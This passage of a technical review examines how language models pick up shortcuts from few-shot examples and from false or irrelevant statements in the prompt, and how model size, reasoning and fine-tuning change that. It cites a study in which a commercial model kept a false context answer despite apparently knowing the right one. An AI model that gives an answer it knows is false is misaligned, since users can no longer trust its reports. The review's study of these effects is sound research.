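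Random selection also protects against accidental shortcuts, especially in longer prompts. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the label and appears in half of all texts. The chance that it matches the labels perfectly, in either direction, is 1 in 8 with four examples, 1 in 128 with eight and about 1 in 33,000 with 16. If texts have 100 such features, on average about 12 of them will predict the labels perfectly in a four-example prompt, and fewer than one in an eight-example prompt.

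Random selection doesn't help when the source of the examples is itself biased. If a company's positive reviews are all long, a model given a thousand randomly chosen reviews will still learn to treat length as a sign of a positive review. Someone then has to look for counterexamples, such as short positive reviews and long negative ones.

A few counterexamples might be enough to offset the biased examples. In the earlier calculation, a text whose length points to the wrong label has a probability of 0.80 under the meaning rule and 0.05 under the length rule. Each such text multiplies the odds in favour of the meaning rule by 16, which cancels the evidence from about 16 biased examples. The odds would therefore stay level if about one example in 17 were a counterexample. If a larger model draws more evidence from both kinds of example in the same proportion, the required share doesn't change.

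The PaLM results are a rough test of this idea, since with the added item, one in 21 solved bets was a counterexample. Accuracy rose by about 17 points at 62B but fell by 6 points at 8B and by about 2 at 540B. A counterexample seems to help most when a model can do the real task but often doesn't. The 8B model probably could not compare the odds at all, and the 540B model was already doing so.

Varied examples can also weaken shortcuts that a model learned in training, such as assuming that a peacock has two legs. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, 16 balanced examples raised overall accuracy by 9.7 to 30.3 points in all five model families tested at around 30 billion parameters. The study included no unbalanced examples for comparison, so balancing may account for only part of the gain. However, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024)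 found that few-shot prompting was not enough to overcome six shortcuts in language tasks, including reliance on overlapping words.

Examples chosen for the highest accuracy on ordinary questions still need to be balanced. Tang and colleagues found that cues misled models even with the best-performing examples, since a shortcut lowers accuracy only when it points to the wrong answer. Masking one word at a time was more useful for finding shortcuts, as the cue was among the words that most affected the model's answers on the misleading test.

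Calibration adjusts a model's output probabilities to correct a general tendency to favour some labels. This is a different problem from shortcuts, which change the answer only when the cue is present. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025), one such tendency, related to the order of the examples, faded without correction as the number of examples rose from 3 to 20.

### Instructions, reasoning and further training

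Another option is to tell the model to ignore the pattern, but older models could fail badly at this, as one of the prize tasks shows. The prompt asks for a sequence that alternates between two symbols but ends unexpectedly, and then gives all but the last symbol. PaLM 540B broke the pattern only 0.1% of the time, or 24.4% after one randomly chosen solved example. The instruction was rather vague, although people understood it easily.

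Clearer warnings do not always work either. Gupta and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on prompts in which a user suggests an answer after claiming to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong. The model chose the suggested option on 71% of questions, compared with 14% when there was no suggestion. The test covered only one small model and used a suggestion rather than a set of examples. But Kossen and colleagues' opening instruction about flipped labels also stopped helping in long prompts.

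Written-out reasoning is better supported by evidence. It raised PaLM 8B's accuracy on hindsight neglect from 14.0% to 56.5%, perhaps because the worked solution showed which rule the examples were meant to teach. But it lowered PaLM 540B's accuracy on repetitive algebra from 79.3% to 64.5%.

The benefit of reasoning first also depends on whether the model can check the answer for itself. When Tulu 3 8B reasoned before answering, the share of correct answers that a cue could change fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models with distracting material in their prompts gave less accurate answers when they reasoned for longer. That comparison sorted each model's answers by length, so the extra reasoning may have been a sign of confusion rather than its cause.

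Developers can also train models to ignore cues, but this can make them ignore correct cues too. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods that train a model to answer the same way whether or not the user suggests an answer. All four made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence. The training worked less well on other kinds of cue, including misleading examples.

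The four methods penalise any change in the answer, even when the cue is right. Ackerman and Panickssery's training against many-shot jailbreaking included tasks that a model could do only by learning from the prompt, and it left the model's ability to learn this way almost intact. Training against shortcuts may need similar tasks, in which following the examples is correct.

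## False statements and irrelevant words in the context

A single word in the prompt can influence a model's answer even if it isn't part of an example. For instance, putting the word "Telescope" before "The capital of Germany is" makes a model more likely to answer "Telescope", although that answer remains very improbable. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this tendency contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do* and found it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Words that started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 could become 10 to 100 times more likely after appearing in the prompt. Unlike copying by induction heads, entrainment does not require the text that preceded the word to recur.

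### Opposite trends with size

Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If one word's score is 1 higher than another's, that word is about 2.7 times as probable. Contextual entrainment is the change in a word's score that the added context causes:

pull = score with the context − score without the context

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this pull in *Better and Worse with Scale*, using seven Cerebras-GPT models (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and six Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion). The table shows the four kinds of context they used, with the question about Germany as an example. The two middle columns give average pulls in Cerebras-GPT over many such questions.

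| Context before the question | Word measured | Pull at 111M | Pull at 13B | Exponent, Cerebras-GPT | Exponent, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | mammals | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Random: "Telescope." | Telescope | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 | +0.16 |

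The exponent here applies to model size, not to the number of examples. In Cerebras-GPT, when a model is ten times as large, a false statement has a bit less than half the effect on it, and a random word has about 1.65 times the effect.

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the context and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they learned in training. A random word is not a claim, so only the copying tendency applies to it. This explanation is a guess based on the models' behaviour, since the study did not examine their internal workings.

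Pythia shows the same trends, and its models all trained on the same amount of text, which makes size a more likely cause. But the trends may not continue indefinitely. In Cerebras-GPT, the pull of a false statement fell to 2.46 at 2.7B and changed little in larger models, while in Pythia it was still falling at 12B.

### Which answer comes out ahead

A smaller pull can come from a higher score for the false answer without any context, rather than from resistance to the false statement. In Cerebras-GPT, this score rose from 3.65 in the smallest model to 6.19 in the largest, perhaps because larger models give higher scores to plausible kinds of answer, such as Munich. The rise accounts for about a third of the fall in the pull, and the rest comes from a lower score with the context present.

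Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, instead use the right answer's score minus the distracting word's score. This margin directly shows which of the two words the model scores higher. The table gives the average margins for Cerebras-GPT with the context present.

| Model | Margin after a false statement | Margin after a random word |
|---|---|---|
| 111M | −5.53 | +5.54 |
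| 1.3B | −0.27 | +8.24 |
| 2.7B | −0.95 | +7.83 |
| 6.7B | −0.11 | +8.55 |
| 13B | +1.03 | +8.24 |

After a false statement, the 111M model typically made the false answer about 250 times as probable as the right one. Only the 13B model gave the right answer a higher probability on average, and only by a factor of about 2.8. The random word was always far less probable than the right answer. At 13B the right answer was still about 3,800 times as probable, so the growing effect of random words would rarely change the model's output.

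In the 13B model, the random word lowered the margin by 2.18 and the false statement lowered it by 1.07. The false statement names Germany and its capital, so it also raised the score of "Berlin", which offset part of the drop.

These are older base models, and each prompt contained only one short piece of context. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 20 newer models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They measured how much including a sentence in the prompt raised the average log-probability of that sentence's tokens as a reply. For statements of opinion, the increase fell with size, from 3.91 in Qwen3 0.6B to 3.35 in Qwen3 32B. For false statements it rose slightly with size, the opposite of Kukreja and colleagues' result. The two measures are not equivalent, because Liu and Chu's averages over every token in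 a sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France", where only one word is false.

### Tests of the answers themselves

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) checked what 31 models answered after one false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models more often gave the answer remembered from training. Across six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between model size and the rate of remembered answers was 0.53. Part of this correlation reflects knowledge rather than resistance to false statements, since the smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models didn't know who wrote the books they were asked about. But most of the models knew the capitals, and larger ones still gave the correct one more often.

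Larger models also seem to respond more to what the statement means. Changing "is London" to "is not London" barely affected how often Pythia 160M favoured London, but lowered the rate for Pythia 12B by 42 percentage points.

The wording of the question could matter more than size. In the standard question format, Qwen3 14B never favoured the remembered capital over the false one in the context. It did so 95% of the time when the prompt instead used "Of course, the capital of Poland is" and similar openings for other countries. Testing with only one format can therefore suggest that a model always follows false statements or that it almost never does.

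Recent commercial models often base their answers on a single false statement in the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed a false sentence before questions about films, books and similar subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Some of the facts were obscure, but even for the best-known third, four of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time.

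These models may have treated the sentence as information they were supposed to use. When the prompt told them to rely on their own knowledge, the five models followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time. Claude's rate also fell when it had given its own answer before seeing the sentence, but it was still 85.1%, so a model can evidently know the right answer and not give it.

### Why flipped labels can have the opposite effect

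Larger models followed flipped labels more in the 2023 experiments, which seems odd if they also resist false statements better. One possible explanation is that the two tests supply very different amounts of evidence. One false sentence is weak evidence against a fact the model has learned well, while dozens of consistently reversed examples are strong evidence that the user wants a different rule.

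Under the Bayesian account of in-context learning, both results could occur together. In this invented example, the large model draws more evidence from every item than the small one does. It also starts with a much firmer belief about the fact, but both models start with the same belief about what the labels mean. The odds are for the answer or rule given in the prompt.

| Test | Starting odds | Effect of each item on the odds | Items | Final odds |
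|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, small model | 2 to 1 against | × 5 | 1 | 2.5 to 1 in favour |
| False statement, large model | 1,000 to 1 against | × 20 | 1 | 50 to 1 against |
| Flipped labels, small model | 10,000 to 1 against | × 1.2 | 32 | 29 to 1 against |
| Flipped labels, large model | 10,000 to 1 against | × 1.5 | 32 | 43 to 1 in favour |

The large model rejects the false statement and follows the flipped labels, while the small model does the reverse. This is an interpretation, because no study has measured these quantities in both tests.

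Jeripity Venkata found that models that had already committed to an answer were more likely to keep it when the fact was well known. After committing, Llama 4 Maverick followed a false sentence in the context 84.6% of the time for the most obscure facts and 53.8% for the best known. Repeating a falsehood can overcome the resistance of larger models. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the falsehood twice instead of once, Pythia models of every size favoured it 85% to 97% of the time.

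The repetition result is ambiguous, though. A second copy of a sentence adds no information and would hardly change a careful reader's mind, so the models may simply have been copying. Flipped labels also differ in kind from false facts, because a user can redefine "negative" to mean praise but can't make Munich the capital of Germany by saying so. Kossen and colleagues, who used longer prompts, found no consistent effect of size on how fully models adapt to flipped labels.

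A direct test would give models from one family, trained on the same data, prompts that differ only in the number and consistency of their false statements. For example, a prompt could give each country's largest non-capital city as its capital: "The capital of France is Marseille", "The capital of Italy is Milan", "The capital of Japan is Yokohama". It would end with a question about Germany's capital, to which the answer under this rule is Hamburg. The prompts would contain from one to several hundred statements. Of two control prompts of the same length, one would use false capitals chosen at random and the other would repeat one false statement.

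Larger models should keep answering "Berlin" more often than small ones after a single sentence stating that Hamburg is the capital of Germany. They should switch to "Hamburg" sooner when the context contains many consistent statements about other countries. Random capitals should not produce the same switch, because they follow no rule. If larger models kept answering "Berlin" however long the context was, or if repetition produced the switch as well as a consistent rule did, the interpretation would be wrong or at least incomplete. Researchers would also need to record each model's odds for Berlin and Hamburg without any context, to separate a stronger initial preference for Berlin from a difference in how much each statement shifts the odds.

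### How training changes reliance on context

Training can change how much a model relies on its context without changing the model's size. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came after eight one-sentence documents written by another AI model. In one version of the training, all eight documents were about an unrelated field, while in another they all supported the correct answer.

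The researchers then tested the models on new questions with supporting documents, misleading documents or none. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy after training with irrelevant documents and the second is accuracy after training with relevant ones.

| Model | Supporting documents | No documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.7% → 73.8% | 28.6% → 23.2% | 25.6% → 8.9% |
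| 1.7B | 68.5% → 79.6% | 40.6% → 37.0% | 32.2% → 17.7% |
| 4B | 81.2% → 87.8% | 54.4% → 49.1% | 39.0% → 22.3% |
| 8B | 84.1% → 89.7% | 57.6% → 55.9% | 41.5% → 23.5% |
| 14B | 86.3% → 89.8% | 64.7% → 58.4% | 43.0% → 28.5% |

At every size, training with relevant rather than irrelevant documents raised accuracy when the test documents were correct and lowered it when they were misleading or absent. The drop without documents was statistically significant at every size except 8B. With misleading documents, accuracy fell by 14.5 to 18 points, about as much as the 17-point difference between the 0.6B and 14B models trained with irrelevant documents.

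The comparison combines two effects, because training with irrelevant documents also taught the models to ignore context. Before fine-tuning, the 14B model scored 36.9% with misleading documents, between the 43.0% and 28.5% in the table. Size also gave the untuned models limited protection against several misleading sentences at once. Compared with no documents, misleading ones lowered accuracy by 8 points at 0.6B and 27 points at 14B. The 0.6B model had far fewer correct answers to lose, but the 14B model also lost a slightly larger share of its no-document accuracy.

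The proposed explanation is that a model can reduce its training loss either by storing knowledge in its weights or by learning to find the answer in the context. When the context reliably contains the answer, finding it there already gives a low loss, so training puts less pressure on the model to store the knowledge. The model then has less stored knowledge to use when the context is missing or wrong.

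To test this, the researchers trained only some of the weights in the three smallest models. Training the attention layers made the models better at using supporting documents, but 6 to 12 points less accurate with misleading ones, than training the feed-forward layers, which prior work associates with stored knowledge. The researchers also ruled out an unfamiliar prompt format as the cause of the lower accuracy without useful documents. When the models received eight irrelevant documents instead of none, those trained with relevant documents still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than the others.

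The effect of size on this trade-off is unclear. Training with relevant documents widened the gap between accuracy with supporting and misleading documents by 42.8 points for the 0.6B model but only 18.0 for the 14B model. The increase was smaller for the 14B model partly because it already did well with supporting documents and had little room to improve. In the study's experiments on much smaller models trained from scratch, the effect of longer training prompts grew with size on two of the four artificial tasks.

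Ordinary instruction tuning can instead make a model pay less attention to the user's text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes this to training examples that the model can answer from what it already knows. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models in three families followed a short false statement less often than their base versions did. Similarly, Liu and Chu found that a false statement about the subject of the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%, but the instruction-tuned version's only from 79.2% to 55.3%.

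Post-training can make a model give the remembered answer more or less often, depending on the developer's methods. Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training made Qwen3 models give it 12.7 points less often on average. For Ministral 3, the instruction-tuned versions gave it 20.9 points more often than the base models, while the reasoning versions gave it 5.0 points less often.

Switching off a few attention heads can reduce entrainment without further training. Liu and Chu switched off 2% to 4% of the heads in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which cut the average pull of a sentence from 2.02 to 1.11. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points when the prompt contained a true but distracting statement, and fell by 2.3 points when it contained no context. Zheng and Shi found a similar set of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and switching them off appeared to leave simple forms of in-context learning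 intact.
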